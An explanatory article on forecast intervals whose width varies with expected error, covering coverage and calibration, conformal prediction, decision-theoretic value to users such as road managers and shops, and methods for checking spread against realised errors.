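# Forecast intervals that widen when a forecast is likely to be wrong, and their value to decision-makers

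## Fixed-width and variable-width forecast intervals

A forecast interval is a range of values with a stated probability of containing the outcome, such as "Tomorrow's high will be between 16 and 24 degrees, with 90% probability." Meteorologists issue such ranges for temperature, and central banks issue them for inflation and growth. Some forecasters use the same width every time, while others widen the range when they expect a large error and narrow it when they expect a small one.

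It is not obvious whether variable-width intervals help people make better decisions, because that depends on several factors that are easy to confuse. Varying the width does seem sensible, and the meteorologists Grimit and Mass write in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty* that everyone who makes weather-dependent decisions would "stand to benefit greatly from knowing the expected accuracy" of a forecast in advance.

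### Point forecasts, intervals and coverage

The simplest forecast is a single number, such as 20 degrees or 400 units sold. This is called a point forecast, and it doesn't show how far off it might be. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) describes a sales manager who wants one target figure for demand because a range is awkward to handle. But a single figure doesn't show the manager the risk of having too much stock, which is expensive to hold, or too little, which means lost sales.

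The usual recipe for an interval starts from the point forecast and adds a margin on each side:

$$\text{point forecast} \pm z \times \text{standard deviation of the error}$$

The error is the outcome minus the forecast, and its standard deviation measures how large errors typically are. The multiplier $z$ depends on the probability the forecaster wants. If errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), $z$ is about 1.645 for a 90% interval.

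A forecaster who always uses the same standard deviation gets a fixed-width interval, and one who changes it from case to case gets a variable-width interval. A fixed-width interval is fixed only for a given lead time, since almost every method has larger errors further ahead. Exponential smoothing, for example, forecasts by averaging the latest observation with the previous forecast. Chatfield gives the variance of its error $h$ steps ahead as $[1 + (h-1)\alpha^2]\sigma^2$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the latest observation and $\sigma^2$ is the variance one step ahead. The interval widens with $h$, but at any given $h$ it is as wide in a quiet month as in a chaotic one.

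To check an interval, one counts. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of outcomes inside their interval}}{\text{number of forecasts}}$$

An outcome that lands exactly on either end counts as inside. Over many forecasts, 90% intervals should have coverage near 90%.

High coverage alone is too easy to achieve. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage. A forecast that puts all its probability on one value is as narrow as possible, but *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) notes that it will probably match the outcomes badly.

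So a good interval should be both calibrated and sharp. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen, and sharp when their intervals or distributions are narrow. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, so one can measure it before the outcomes are known. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

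### Calm days and difficult days

Suppose a forecaster predicts temperature in a place where half the days are calm and the other half are difficult to forecast. The forecast errors are normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 1 degree on calm days and 3 degrees on difficult days. The forecaster knows each morning which kind of day it will be.

To use the same width for a 90% interval every day, the forecaster needs a half-width $c$ that makes the two coverages average 90%. This requires $\Phi(c) + \Phi(c/3) = 1.9$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, so $c$ is about 3.85. A variable-width interval instead has a half-width of 1.645 times the day's standard deviation.

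| | Calm days | Difficult days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | ±3.85, covers nearly 100% | ±3.85, covers 80% | ±3.85, covers 90% |
| Variable width | ±1.64, covers 90% | ±4.93, covers 90% | ±3.29 on average, covers 90% |

Over a hundred days, each method misses about ten times. Nearly all of the fixed interval's misses fall on difficult days, while the variable interval misses five times on easy days and five times on difficult ones. The two methods look equally reliable to anyone who checks only the total, although the variable intervals are about 15% narrower on average.

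The missing check is conditional coverage, or coverage within a given kind of case. Average width is no substitute for it. Intervals of about ±2.04 on calm days and ±4.22 on difficult days also cover 90% of all days. Their average half-width is even smaller, at 3.13, because they cover 96% of calm days but only 84% of difficult ones.

The same pattern appears in real measurements of steel. Boruah (2026), in *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, trained a model on 437 samples to predict how much repeated stress a steel can bear. The 90% intervals came from conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set interval widths that reach a chosen average coverage. In its plain form, the method sets the width of every interval from one number, roughly the 90th percentile of those errors. These constant-width intervals covered 91.8% of the test samples but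 only 75.8% of the quarter with the highest predicted strength, where engineers have the least margin.

Boruah then trained a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors and scaled the interval widths accordingly. Coverage in the four quarters then ranged from 87.2% to 94.0%, with no increase in average width. The second model had to learn from errors on samples that the first had not seen in training, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small and using them makes the widths closer to constant. The evidence comes from a single small dataset that Boruah split at random 50 times, so the 50 runs share most of their data. Still, the 14-point shortfall of the fixed-width intervals in the riskiest quarter is hard to attribute to chance.

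Average coverage is easier to guarantee than coverage for each individual case, which is partly why people check only the average. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain that no method can guarantee the right coverage for every case without assumptions about how the data arise. A method can aim for the right coverage within groups chosen in advance, but this takes more data. They also note that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe average coverage as "personalized" uncertainty. Christoffersen (1998) made a similar complaint in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, writing that most work on intervals assumed errors of constant variance even where this was clearly false, and then tested only average coverage.

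Good information can also improve a forecast whose width never varies. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, a number $\mu$ is drawn at random each day, and the outcome is then normal around $\mu$ with standard deviation 1. An ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and centres the forecast there. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and issues the same distribution every day, with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 rounds both pass the standard calibration check, but the ideal forecaster's 90% interval is always ±1.64 around $\mu$, while the climatological one is always ±2.33 around zero. The ideal forecaster does better by moving the centre, so a study that attributes a benefit to variable width has to rule out better centres as the cause.

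### A fixed range with a changing probability

The forecaster in the example could also distinguish calm days from difficult ones by keeping the range fixed and changing the stated probability. The forecast error is within 2 degrees about 95% of the time on calm days and about 50% of the time on difficult ones. Publishing these probabilities gives the same information as publishing ±1.64 on calm days and ±4.93 on difficult ones, because a user who knows that errors are normally distributed can calculate the standard deviation from either.

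Readers can't tell how confident a forecaster is from a range without a probability. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, consider the statement that tomorrow's high will be between 70 and 76 degrees Fahrenheit. The forecaster may be almost certain of this in stable weather but give it only an even chance in changeable weather.

Murphy and Winkler tried out both formats with four experienced forecasters at the Denver weather office between August 1972 and March 1973. Two of them gave ranges of varying width at fixed probabilities of 50% and 75%. The other two gave ranges 5 and 9 degrees wide and attached whatever probability seemed right. (Murphy and Winkler call this second format fixed-width too, but it differs from the constant ±3.85 above, whose probability never moves either.)

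The variable-width intervals performed well, containing the temperature 45.5% and 73.5% of the time over 132 forecasts. The forecasters who used fixed-width intervals were overconfident. Their average stated probabilities were 60% and 80%, but the temperature fell inside the intervals 46% and 66% of the time. People may find it easier to adjust an interval's width than a probability. But a different pair of forecasters used each format, and one of the two who gave probabilities also tended to forecast too low, which would lower the hit rate in any format, so the effect of the format can't be separated from differences between the forecasters.

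### Where the expected size of an error comes from

In the example the forecaster simply knows which days are difficult. Real forecasters have to get this from somewhere.

Meteorologists mostly estimate a forecast's uncertainty from an ensemble, which is many runs of a forecasting model from slightly different starting points or with slightly different versions of the model. When the runs differ widely, the forecast is presumably less certain, so their standard deviation, called the spread, serves as a forecast of the error's size. Forecasters can judge the spread only over many cases because, as Grimit and Mass put it, uncertainty is a whole distribution of errors and any observed error is a single draw from it. In the example, the error is under 1 degree on 26% of difficult days and over 2 degrees on about 5% of calm days, so neither outcome proves the forecaster wrong.

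Past errors in similar cases can also set the interval's width, which is useful when the ensemble is biased or small. Grimit and Mass group old forecasts by their spread and use the errors in each group as the error forecast for new cases that fall in it. Boruah's second model does something similar for steel. The result depends heavily on which cases count as similar. Since March 2017 the Federal Reserve's published projections have included uncertainty bands that it computes from forecast errors over a 20-year window, according to Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2017), in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*. A window that long mixes recessions with quiet years, so the width hardly changes from one quarter to the next.

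Clark and colleagues let the variance change instead. In a stochastic volatility model, the logarithm of the error variance takes a random step each period:

$$\log \lambda_t = \log \lambda_{t-1} + \nu_t$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the variance in period $t$ and $\nu_t$ is the random step. The model estimates the path of $\lambda_t$ from the forecast errors, so the bands widen after a run of large errors and narrow again when forecasting gets easier. When the model is fitted to US survey forecasts, which go back to 1969 for some variables, the estimated variances fall during the Great Moderation (the long stable period that began in the mid-1980s) and rise temporarily with each recession. Because a model of this kind relies on past errors, it can widen the bands once a recession has begun to disrupt forecasts, but it has little basis for widening them beforehand.

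The remaining source is judgement. The Denver forecasters used it, with mixed success. Their errors were only weakly larger when their ranges were wider, and they barely widened their ranges for forecasts 24 hours ahead compared with 12, although the longer forecasts missed more often. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can be asked for a range too. Qin and Andriushchenko put 1,000 questions with numerical answers to 11 of them and asked for 90% intervals. All 11 gave wider intervals where their estimates were further off. None came near 90% coverage, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed 79.1%. So a judge can have a fair sense of which cases are harder and still be too confident about all of them. (The first result may flatter the models a little: the comparison divides both the width and the error by the true value, which by itself pushes the two to rise together.)

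### What "useful" depends on

A forecaster who wants to know whether variable width is worth the trouble has four questions to answer:

1. Can anyone predict the size of the error before the outcome is known?
2. Does the width of the published interval follow that size?
3. Does the user's best action depend on the width?
4. Do users act on it?

Testing whether the size of forecast errors is predictable requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes. Forecasters can sort the cases by a signal that was available in advance, such as ensemble spread, and check whether the size of the errors differs between groups. If every day in the example had the same standard deviation, there would be no systematic difference between groups, and a fixed-width interval would be the right one.

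Interval widths can also vary without any relation to the likely forecast error. Suppose the forecaster chooses between the ±1.64 and ±4.93 intervals by coin toss. The average half-width is still 3.29, but overall coverage drops to about 80%, and the narrow intervals contain the outcome on only about 66% of the days they are used. This is worse than using a fixed width. Forecasters can detect the problem by comparing widths with realised errors, using either conditional coverage or the interval score, which penalises both width and misses. Properly matched intervals score better than fixed ones on this measure.

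A user's best action depends on more than the record of forecast errors. When a grower is told that tonight's low will be 3 degrees, the chance of frost is about 0.1% if the weather is easy to forecast and 16% if it is hard to forecast. Whether the grower should act differently in the two cases depends on what frost damage and protection cost. Someone who only needs a best guess would plan for 3 degrees in both. Decision theory can identify which users should act on the difference, and replaying decisions on past data can estimate how much they would gain, assuming they respond perfectly.

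Real users may not benefit from intervals that vary in width. Hullman and colleagues point out that a set of possible answers with a coverage guarantee comes with no rule for choosing among them, so two people can reasonably act differently on the same set. Evidence of a benefit has to come from experiments with people and from the records of institutions that publish ranges. An experiment that gives some people an interval and others a single number tests whether ranges help at all. To test whether varying the width helps, the comparison group needs a fixed-width interval.

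## Decision theory: when the width should change what a user does

When a forecaster publishes an interval of the right width every day, some users should often change their decisions because of the width and others can ignore it, depending on how much their mistakes harm them.

### Free information and the ideal user

An ideal user never loses, on average, by learning something relevant for free. Take a user who must act without knowing whether the day is calm or difficult. The best this user can do is pick the single action with the lowest average cost over both kinds of day. An informed user can pick the best action for each kind, and can always copy the uninformed user by choosing the same action on both. So the informed user does at least as well:

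$$\sum_k p_k \min_a C(a,k) \;\le\; \min_a \sum_k p_k\, C(a,k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of days of kind $k$, and $C(a,k)$ is the expected cost of action $a$ on such a day. The left side is the informed user's cost and the right side is the uninformed user's. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms credits the proof to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good and reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s. Hullman and colleagues use the gap between the two sides to measure the value of uncertainty information.

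The gap is zero when the same action is best on every kind of day. The information is then useless to the user, even though it is correct and free. Richardson (2017), in *Ensemble forecast products*, a presentation on the European weather centre's forecasts, similarly says that forecasts in general have value only if people do something they would not otherwise have done.

David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compared sources of information across all decision problems at once. One source is more informative than another if its users can achieve every result that users of the other source can, whatever the available actions and their losses. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) explains an equivalent condition, that the less informative source is a garbled version of the other. This means someone could reproduce its signals by scrambling the better source's signals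 without knowing the true state of the world. In 1951 Blackwell proved the equivalence only for problems with two possible states. Others soon extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction too.

A forecaster who keeps the same point forecasts but replaces the varying width with a constant one is garbling the forecast by deleting information. The variable-width version is therefore at least as good for every ideal user. Blackwell's ranking doesn't guarantee this when the point forecasts differ. Suppose Anna's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 3 on difficult days, the two kinds of day are equally common, and her intervals show which kind each day is. Ben's errors have a standard deviation of 2.1 every day. Ben's average squared error is 4.41 and Anna's is 5, so Ben is better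 for a user who cares about squared error. But for a shop that loses 9 on each missing unit and 1 on each spare one, Anna's forecasts lead to an average cost of 3.51 a day, against 3.69 for Ben's, under the stock-ordering rule below.

The theorem also assumes that the user updates beliefs correctly, acts on them, and doesn't change the outcome by gathering the information. Skyrms illustrates the last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists other known exceptions, such as when other people react to the information. For example, if everyone can see that tomorrow's storm is hard to predict, insurers may raise their prices before anyone has bought cover.

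### When only the mean matters

Some users should ignore the width even when it is right. Suppose the loss is the square of the distance between the action $a$ and the outcome $Y$, which has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then:

$$E\left[(a-Y)^2\right] = (a-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The user controls only the first term, which is smallest when $a=\mu$. The remaining loss is 1 on a calm day and 9 on a difficult day, but the best action is the same on both, so the user needs only the mean to choose it.

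Under certainty equivalence, the user acts as though the mean were certain to happen. Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil showed that it also holds for a series of linked decisions. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) proved that, under certain conditions, the first step of the best plan is the same as if every uncertain quantity were replaced with its average. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, give the standard conditions, which are that the payoff is quadratic, the system evolves linearly, and the shocks are normal. More volatile shocks then make the user worse off without changing the decision rule.

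In a numerical check in *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture by the open-source economics project QuantEcon, a controller tries to keep a drifting quantity near zero. Its loss increases with both the squared deviation and the squared correction. As the standard deviation of the shocks varies from 0 to 3, the best correction stays at about 52% of the current deviation, while the part of the expected loss that comes from the shocks grows with their variance.

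This depends on the controller trusting the model. Hansen and Sargent also consider a decision-maker who suspects the model is slightly wrong and wants a rule that performs acceptably even under the worst of the nearby alternative models. The best rule then does depend on volatility, even though the payoff is still quadratic.

### Salting a road

Many decisions are a choice between acting and not acting, and the width of a forecast interval can reverse that choice. Suppose salting a road costs 1,000 and always prevents freezing, while an unsalted road that freezes costs 6,000. If the chance that the road freezes without salt is $p$, not salting costs $6{,}000p$ on average. The road manager should salt when this exceeds 1,000, so when $p$ is above 1 in 6, or about 17%.

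Tonight's forecast low is 2 degrees above freezing, and errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm days and 3 on difficult ones.

| | Chance of frost | Expected cost unsalted | Cost of salting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 2% | 137 | 1,000 | Leave it |
| Difficult day | 25% | 1,515 | 1,000 | Salt |

The same point forecast calls for opposite actions on the two kinds of day. If the two kinds are equally common and the manager can't tell them apart, the chance of frost is about 14%, and the best policy is to leave the road alone, at an average cost of 826. A manager who sees the width pays 568 on average, 31% less.

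That large saving applies only to forecasts near the threshold. The manager should salt when the forecast is less than $0.97\sigma$ above freezing, because a normal variable has a 1 in 6 chance of falling more than 0.97 standard deviations below its mean. The cutoff is 0.97 degrees on calm days and 2.90 on difficult ones. The manager should salt on both kinds of day if the forecast is 0.5 degrees, and on neither if it is 5 degrees. A manager whose forecasts rarely fall between the two cutoffs gains very little from the width.

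A wide interval isn't always a reason to take more precautions. If salting cost 4,000, the manager should salt only when frost is more than two-thirds likely. A forecast of 1 degree below freezing means an 84% chance of frost on a calm day and 63% on a difficult one, so the manager should salt on the calm day but not on the difficult one. If salting cost 3,000, the threshold would be one half, and the manager should salt whenever the forecast is below freezing, however wide the interval is.

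### Ordering stock

A shop ordering stock chooses an amount, so it can adjust its order a little for every change in the interval's width. Operations researchers call this choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. *Robust Dynamic Staffing with Predictions* (Feng, Manshadi and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the economist Edgeworth in 1888.

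Let $q$ be the order and $D$ the demand. Each unit short costs $c_u$ and each unit left over costs $c_o$. Ordering one more unit saves $c_u$ if demand exceeds $q$ and wastes $c_o$ if it doesn't. The shop should keep adding units until the two balance:

$$c_u\,P(D>q) = c_o\,P(D\le q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(D\le q)=\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

If each unit short costs the shop 9 and each unit left over costs 1, the shop should order the 90th percentile of demand, because 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If demand is normal, this order equals the point forecast plus a buffer of $1.28\sigma$.

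For any buffer $b$, the expected cost is

$$c_o\, b + (c_u+c_o)\,\sigma\left[\phi\!\left(\tfrac{b}{\sigma}\right)-\tfrac{b}{\sigma}\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{b}{\sigma}\right)\right)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left. The part after $(c_u+c_o)$ is the average number of units short. At the best buffer, $b=z\sigma$, most of this cancels and leaves $(c_u+c_o)\,\phi(z)\,\sigma$, which is $1.755\sigma$ for this shop.

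Suppose the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 unit on half the days and 3 units on the other half. A shop that can't tell these days apart does best with a buffer of 2.58 units above the forecast every day, which is enough to cover demand on 90% of all days.

| | Calm day | Difficult day | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer follows the spread | buffer 1.28, cost 1.75 | buffer 3.84, cost 5.26 | 3.51 |
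| Best single buffer | buffer 2.58, cost 2.59 | buffer 2.58, cost 5.82 | 4.21 |

Following the spread saves about 17%. About 60% of the saving comes on calm days, when the shop stops carrying stock it doesn't need.

The size of the saving depends on how lopsided the costs are:

| Cost per unit short : cost per unit over | Saving from following the spread |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0% |
| 3 : 1 | 5.5% |
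| 9 : 1 | 17% |
| 99 : 1 | 27% |

When a spare unit and a missing unit cost the same, the shop should order the median. If demand is normally distributed, the median is the point forecast, so the best buffer is zero every day. When a spare unit costs more than a missing one, the savings are the same, but the shop should order less on difficult days.

The saving also depends on how much the spread varies. If the standard deviations are 1.8 and 2.2, a buffer that follows them still costs 3.51, because the average standard deviation is still 2. But the best single buffer costs only 3.54, so the saving is 0.8%. The saving is small because the extra cost of a wrong buffer grows roughly with the square of the error, so small errors add little. When the spread barely changes from day to day, a forecaster can publish a fixed width at almost no extra cost to this shop.

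These savings depend on the widths being right. If the forecaster assigned the labels "calm" and "difficult" by coin toss and the shop believed them, the average cost would be 4.70, which is 12% worse than ignoring the labels. More generally, if the forecaster mislabels both kinds of day equally often, a shop that believes the labels gains only when more than about 71% of them are right. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because an ideal user would know how often the labels were wrong and would adjust the buffer less, though a real shop may have no way of knowing the error rate.

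The forecaster doesn't need perfect calibration, though. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that if a forecast passes $m$ particular checks, the best policy for a user who minimises expected cost and chooses among $m$ actions is to act as if the forecast were correct. The road manager has two actions, so the forecaster checks whether the frost probabilities are right on average over the nights when they lead the manager to salt, and separately over the nights when they don't. These checks suit a forecaster who knows the user's costs, but a forecaster who publishes for everybody doesn't know them.

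Hullman and colleagues consider users who know something the forecaster doesn't. A probability can be calibrated on all the model's inputs and still be wrong for a manager who knows that one bridge always freezes first. That manager can do worse by relying on the forecast alone than on private knowledge alone, and does best by combining them.

### Waiting, hedging and declining

The road manager and the shop must act at once. Users with more options often benefit more from knowing the width. Suppose the road manager can pay to wait until the evening, when the low will be known, and salt only if the road is going to freeze. At a forecast of 2 degrees, waiting is worth up to 114 on a calm day, because the manager would otherwise leave the road unsalted and it would freeze only 2% of the time. On a difficult day, waiting is worth up to 748, because the manager would otherwise salt every time,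 though the road would freeze only a quarter of the time.

Even a user with squared-error loss should look at the width if declining to act is possible. Suppose this user can refer a case to a specialist for a fee of 4. With the width, the user handles the calm days (expected loss 1) and refers the difficult ones, for an average of 2.5. Without it, the expected loss is 5 every day, so the user refers every case and pays 4 each time. Certainty equivalence holds for the choice of $a$ but not for the choice of whether to decide at all. Hullman and colleagues likewise treat abstention as one more action with its own loss. Their example is a doctor who postpones a diagnosis to gather more evidence.

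A user can hedge by committing less when the forecast is more uncertain. For example, a trader who expects to gain $\mu$ per unit and dislikes variance might choose a position $a$ to maximise $a\mu - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}a^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gain per unit and $\gamma$ is how strongly the trader dislikes variance. The best position is $\mu/(\gamma\sigma^2)$, which, for the same $\mu$ and $\gamma$, is nine times larger when $\sigma$ is 1 than when it is 3.

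Feng and colleagues, who worked with Amazon's delivery business, study a delivery station that must hire workers for a future day. As the day approaches, forecasts of the workload improve, but fewer workers remain available. In the simplest version, each new forecast is an interval that contains the true demand, and the station can't undo a hire. The rule with the best worst-case result is to hire as early as possible, but never beyond the lower end of the current interval plus a set allowance for overstaffing. With an allowance of 5, the station can hire up to 85 workers when the interval is 80 to 120, and up to 100 once it narrows to 95 to 105.

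The allowance comes from limits on the interval's width at each date, which the station knows from the start. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing how fast forecast intervals narrow as the day approaches, and fixed-width intervals provide that too. Feng and colleagues also give a version that recalculates the plan after each new interval, so it can make use of an interval that is narrower than the limit.

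### What an interval leaves out

A 90% interval usually gives the 5th and 95th percentiles, but the shop needs the 90th. If demand is normally distributed, the shop can divide the half-width by 1.645 to get $\sigma$, then multiply by 1.28 to get the distance from the mean to the 90th percentile. If it orders the upper end of the interval instead, it pays 3.71 a day on average rather than 3.51.

Without the normal assumption, the interval barely narrows down the 90th percentile. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 to 120 as the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of demand. Demand could be near 80 on almost every day with occasional surges, or near 120 on most days, so the 90th percentile could be anywhere in between. The interval also doesn't show how far outcomes go beyond its ends, which can matter most to someone building a flood wall.

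The road manager would salt too often by salting whenever the interval includes freezing. With normal errors, this rule means salting whenever the chance of frost exceeds 5%, which would be right if an unsalted freeze cost 20 times as much as salting. Here it costs six times as much. On a difficult day with a forecast of 4 degrees, the interval runs from −0.9 to 8.9. The chance of frost is only 9%, so leaving the road unsalted costs 547 on average, while salting costs almost twice that.

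### Users who guard against the worst case

Some users would rather have a guarantee, such as "with 90% probability, my cost will be no more than this", than the lowest average cost. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider users who want this guaranteed figure, called value at risk in finance, to be as low as possible on average. They contrast these users with those who maximise expected utility, who should get calibrated probabilities and act as if they were true. Users who care about value at risk should instead get a prediction set, which is a list or range of outcomes with a stated coverage.

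If a user knows only the prediction set and its average coverage, which must be above 50%, the best policy is provably the max-min rule. The user finds the worst outcome in the set for each action, then chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying this rule to a well-designed set also provably serves this kind of user as well as knowing the full distribution would, even though the set leaves out much of the information in the distribution.

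The set has to be designed for the decision, however, and an ordinary interval may not be. On the difficult night with a forecast of 4 degrees, the interval from −0.9 to 8.9 includes freezing temperatures, so a manager who applies the max-min rule to it salts the road. But a manager who knows the whole distribution and wants a 90% guarantee would leave the road alone, because there is a 91% chance that doing so costs nothing. The max-min rule leads to this choice if the set is "anything above freezing".

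These users also don't necessarily want the same coverage in easy and hard cases. Kiyani and colleagues' best sets can cover some cases more often than others, as long as average coverage meets the target. For a user whose loss is the size of the miss, the guaranteed limit on the loss is the interval's half-width. The best sets for the calm and difficult days are then the intervals with the smallest average width, which covered 96% of calm days and 84% of difficult ones. Equal conditional coverage is the natural standard for a forecaster with many unknown users, but it isn't best for all of them.

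Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that value at risk ignores how bad the remaining 10% of cases can be. They keep the worst-case outlook but apply it to the expected loss. If the set misses with probability $\alpha$, the worst expected loss of an action is

$$\ell^{\text{in}} + \alpha\,\max(\ell^{\text{out}}-\ell^{\text{in}},\,0)$$

where $\ell^{\text{in}}$ and $\ell^{\text{out}}$ are the action's largest losses inside and outside the set. The user should choose the action for which this is smallest.

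On a calm night with a forecast of 2 degrees, the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which excludes freezing. A manager who follows the max-min rule therefore doesn't salt the road, however much a freeze would cost. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, the worst expected cost of not salting is 10% of the cost of a freeze, so the manager spends 1,000 on salting once a freeze would cost more than 10,000. A manager who knows the errors are normal would salt only if a freeze would cost more than about 44,000, because the true chance of frost is 2%. Wang and Dobriban's rule protects against a very costly freeze that max-min ignores, but it leads to a lot of unnecessary salting. They derive the rule for sets that have the right coverage in every case, but in practice apply it to sets that have it only on average.

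Hullman and colleagues accept that the max-min rule suits cautious users and may be reasonable in medicine. They object that a user who wants to minimize expected loss needs to know how likely each member of the set is, which the set doesn't show. In their example, states A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% set contains only B and C. A user who splits the 95% in proportion to the prior probabilities gives C a probability of 32%, while one who treats every member of the set as equally likely gives it 50%. If C is a disease and treatment is worthwhile when its probability is above 40%, only the second user treats. Hullman and colleagues note that such users may do better or worse than someone who never saw the set.

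The same difficulty affects numerical intervals when the shape of the distribution is unknown. If the road manager knows only that 5% of outcomes fall below −0.9 degrees and 5% above 8.9, the chance of frost could be anything from 5% to 95%, a range that includes the manager's threshold of 17%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise probabilities like these under the plausible decision theories for them. A forecaster can remove much of the ambiguity by stating the shape of the distribution or publishing several percentiles.

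## How interval width is checked against realised errors

Forecasters can learn little about an interval's width from a single error, so they have to check many widths together. The usual ways of doing this can lead to opposite conclusions about the same intervals.

### Correlating spread with error

The traditional check is the correlation, over many forecasts, between the spread and the size of the error. This correlation can be well below 1 even for a good forecaster. It is only 0.51 for the temperature forecaster from the first section, who knows the right standard deviation every morning.

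When errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma$, or about $0.80\sigma$. If $\sigma$ changes from day to day, its correlation with the size of the error is

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\mathrm{SD}(\sigma)}{\sqrt{E[\sigma^2]-\tfrac{2}{\pi}E[\sigma]^2}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the error's size. When $\sigma$ is 1 on half the days and 3 on the other half, the formula gives a correlation of 0.80/1.57, or 0.51. When $\sigma$ is 1.8 on half the days and 2.2 on the other half, it gives 0.16/1.22, or 0.13. The forecaster's $\sigma$ is correct every day in both cases. In a record of 100 days, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.1, so the second forecaster could easily seem to have no skill.

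The Glossary of Meteorology's *Spread skill correlation* explains that spread estimates the expected size of the error, not the error in an individual case. Even if the spread $\sigma$ varied enormously, its correlation with the size of the error would never exceed $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, a limit that Grimit and Mass derive from work by Houtekamer in 1993. They report that the standard deviation of the logarithm of the spread is typically 0.3 to 0.5 in real ensembles, which would give a perfect forecaster a correlation between 0.36 and 0.53. *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* (Whitaker and Loughe, 1998) adds that spread is likely to be most useful when it is far above or below its usual value.

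The score also depends on how one measures spread and error. Jewson's *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature* lists four common definitions, which pair the absolute or squared error with the standard deviation or the variance. Correlating squared error with variance lowers the perfect forecaster's score from 0.51 to 0.40, and the limit from 0.80 to 0.58.

Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, therefore compare the correlation with what a perfect forecaster would score:

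$$\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}-r_{\text{reference}}}{r_{\text{perfect}}-r_{\text{reference}}}$$

The calculation of $r_{\text{perfect}}$ treats one randomly chosen ensemble member as the outcome, so the spread is right by construction. The reference can be zero, the score of a constant error distribution. With that reference, a forecaster who scores 0.34 when $r_{\text{perfect}}$ is 0.51 gets 67%. The ratio can exceed 100% when the widths vary too little. If a forecaster published standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.2 when the right ones were 1 and 3, the correlation would be 0.51 against a supposed maximum of 0.13.

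A ratio of 100% doesn't show that the variation is worth publishing, since the perfect forecaster with standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.2 also gets 100%. Hopson's *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) therefore assesses both whether the spread varies enough to matter and whether it follows the expected error. Hopson and colleagues measure the amount of variation by dividing the squared average spread by the average squared spread. This ratio is 1 when the spread never changes, 0.80 in the example, and 0.99 when the standard deviations are 1.8 and 2.2.

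The correlation between interval width and error size stays the same if the forecaster doubles every width or adds a constant to all of them. Jewson argues that one can judge the spread only after calibrating it, by fitting a standard deviation of $\gamma+\delta s$ to past errors, where $s$ is the raw spread. If $\gamma$ is large and $\delta s$ barely varies, a user can ignore the changes in spread, even if they are real. *Probabilistic temperature forecasting* reaches the same conclusion from temperature forecasts whose spread had a statistically significant relationship with the error but improved the final forecast only slightly.

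### Sorting forecasts by width

Forecasters can average out much of the luck by sorting forecasts into groups by width and comparing the predicted squared error in each group with the actual average. In the example, the forecaster predicts 1 for the narrow group and 9 for the wide group, and the actual averages are 1 and 9. If the forecaster had assigned the widths by coin toss, both groups would average 5. If the forecaster had published standard deviations of 1 and 3 when the right ones were 1.8 and 2.2, the averages would be 3.24 and 4.84, so the widths would be in the right order but the difference between them would be exaggerated.

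Some researchers reduce these groups to a single number. *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (2025), for example, measures how closely average width and average error rise together. This measure would be just as high for the exaggerated widths as for the right ones. The slope of the line through the group averages is more informative, because it is 1 for the right widths, 0.2 for the exaggerated ones and 0 for the coin toss.

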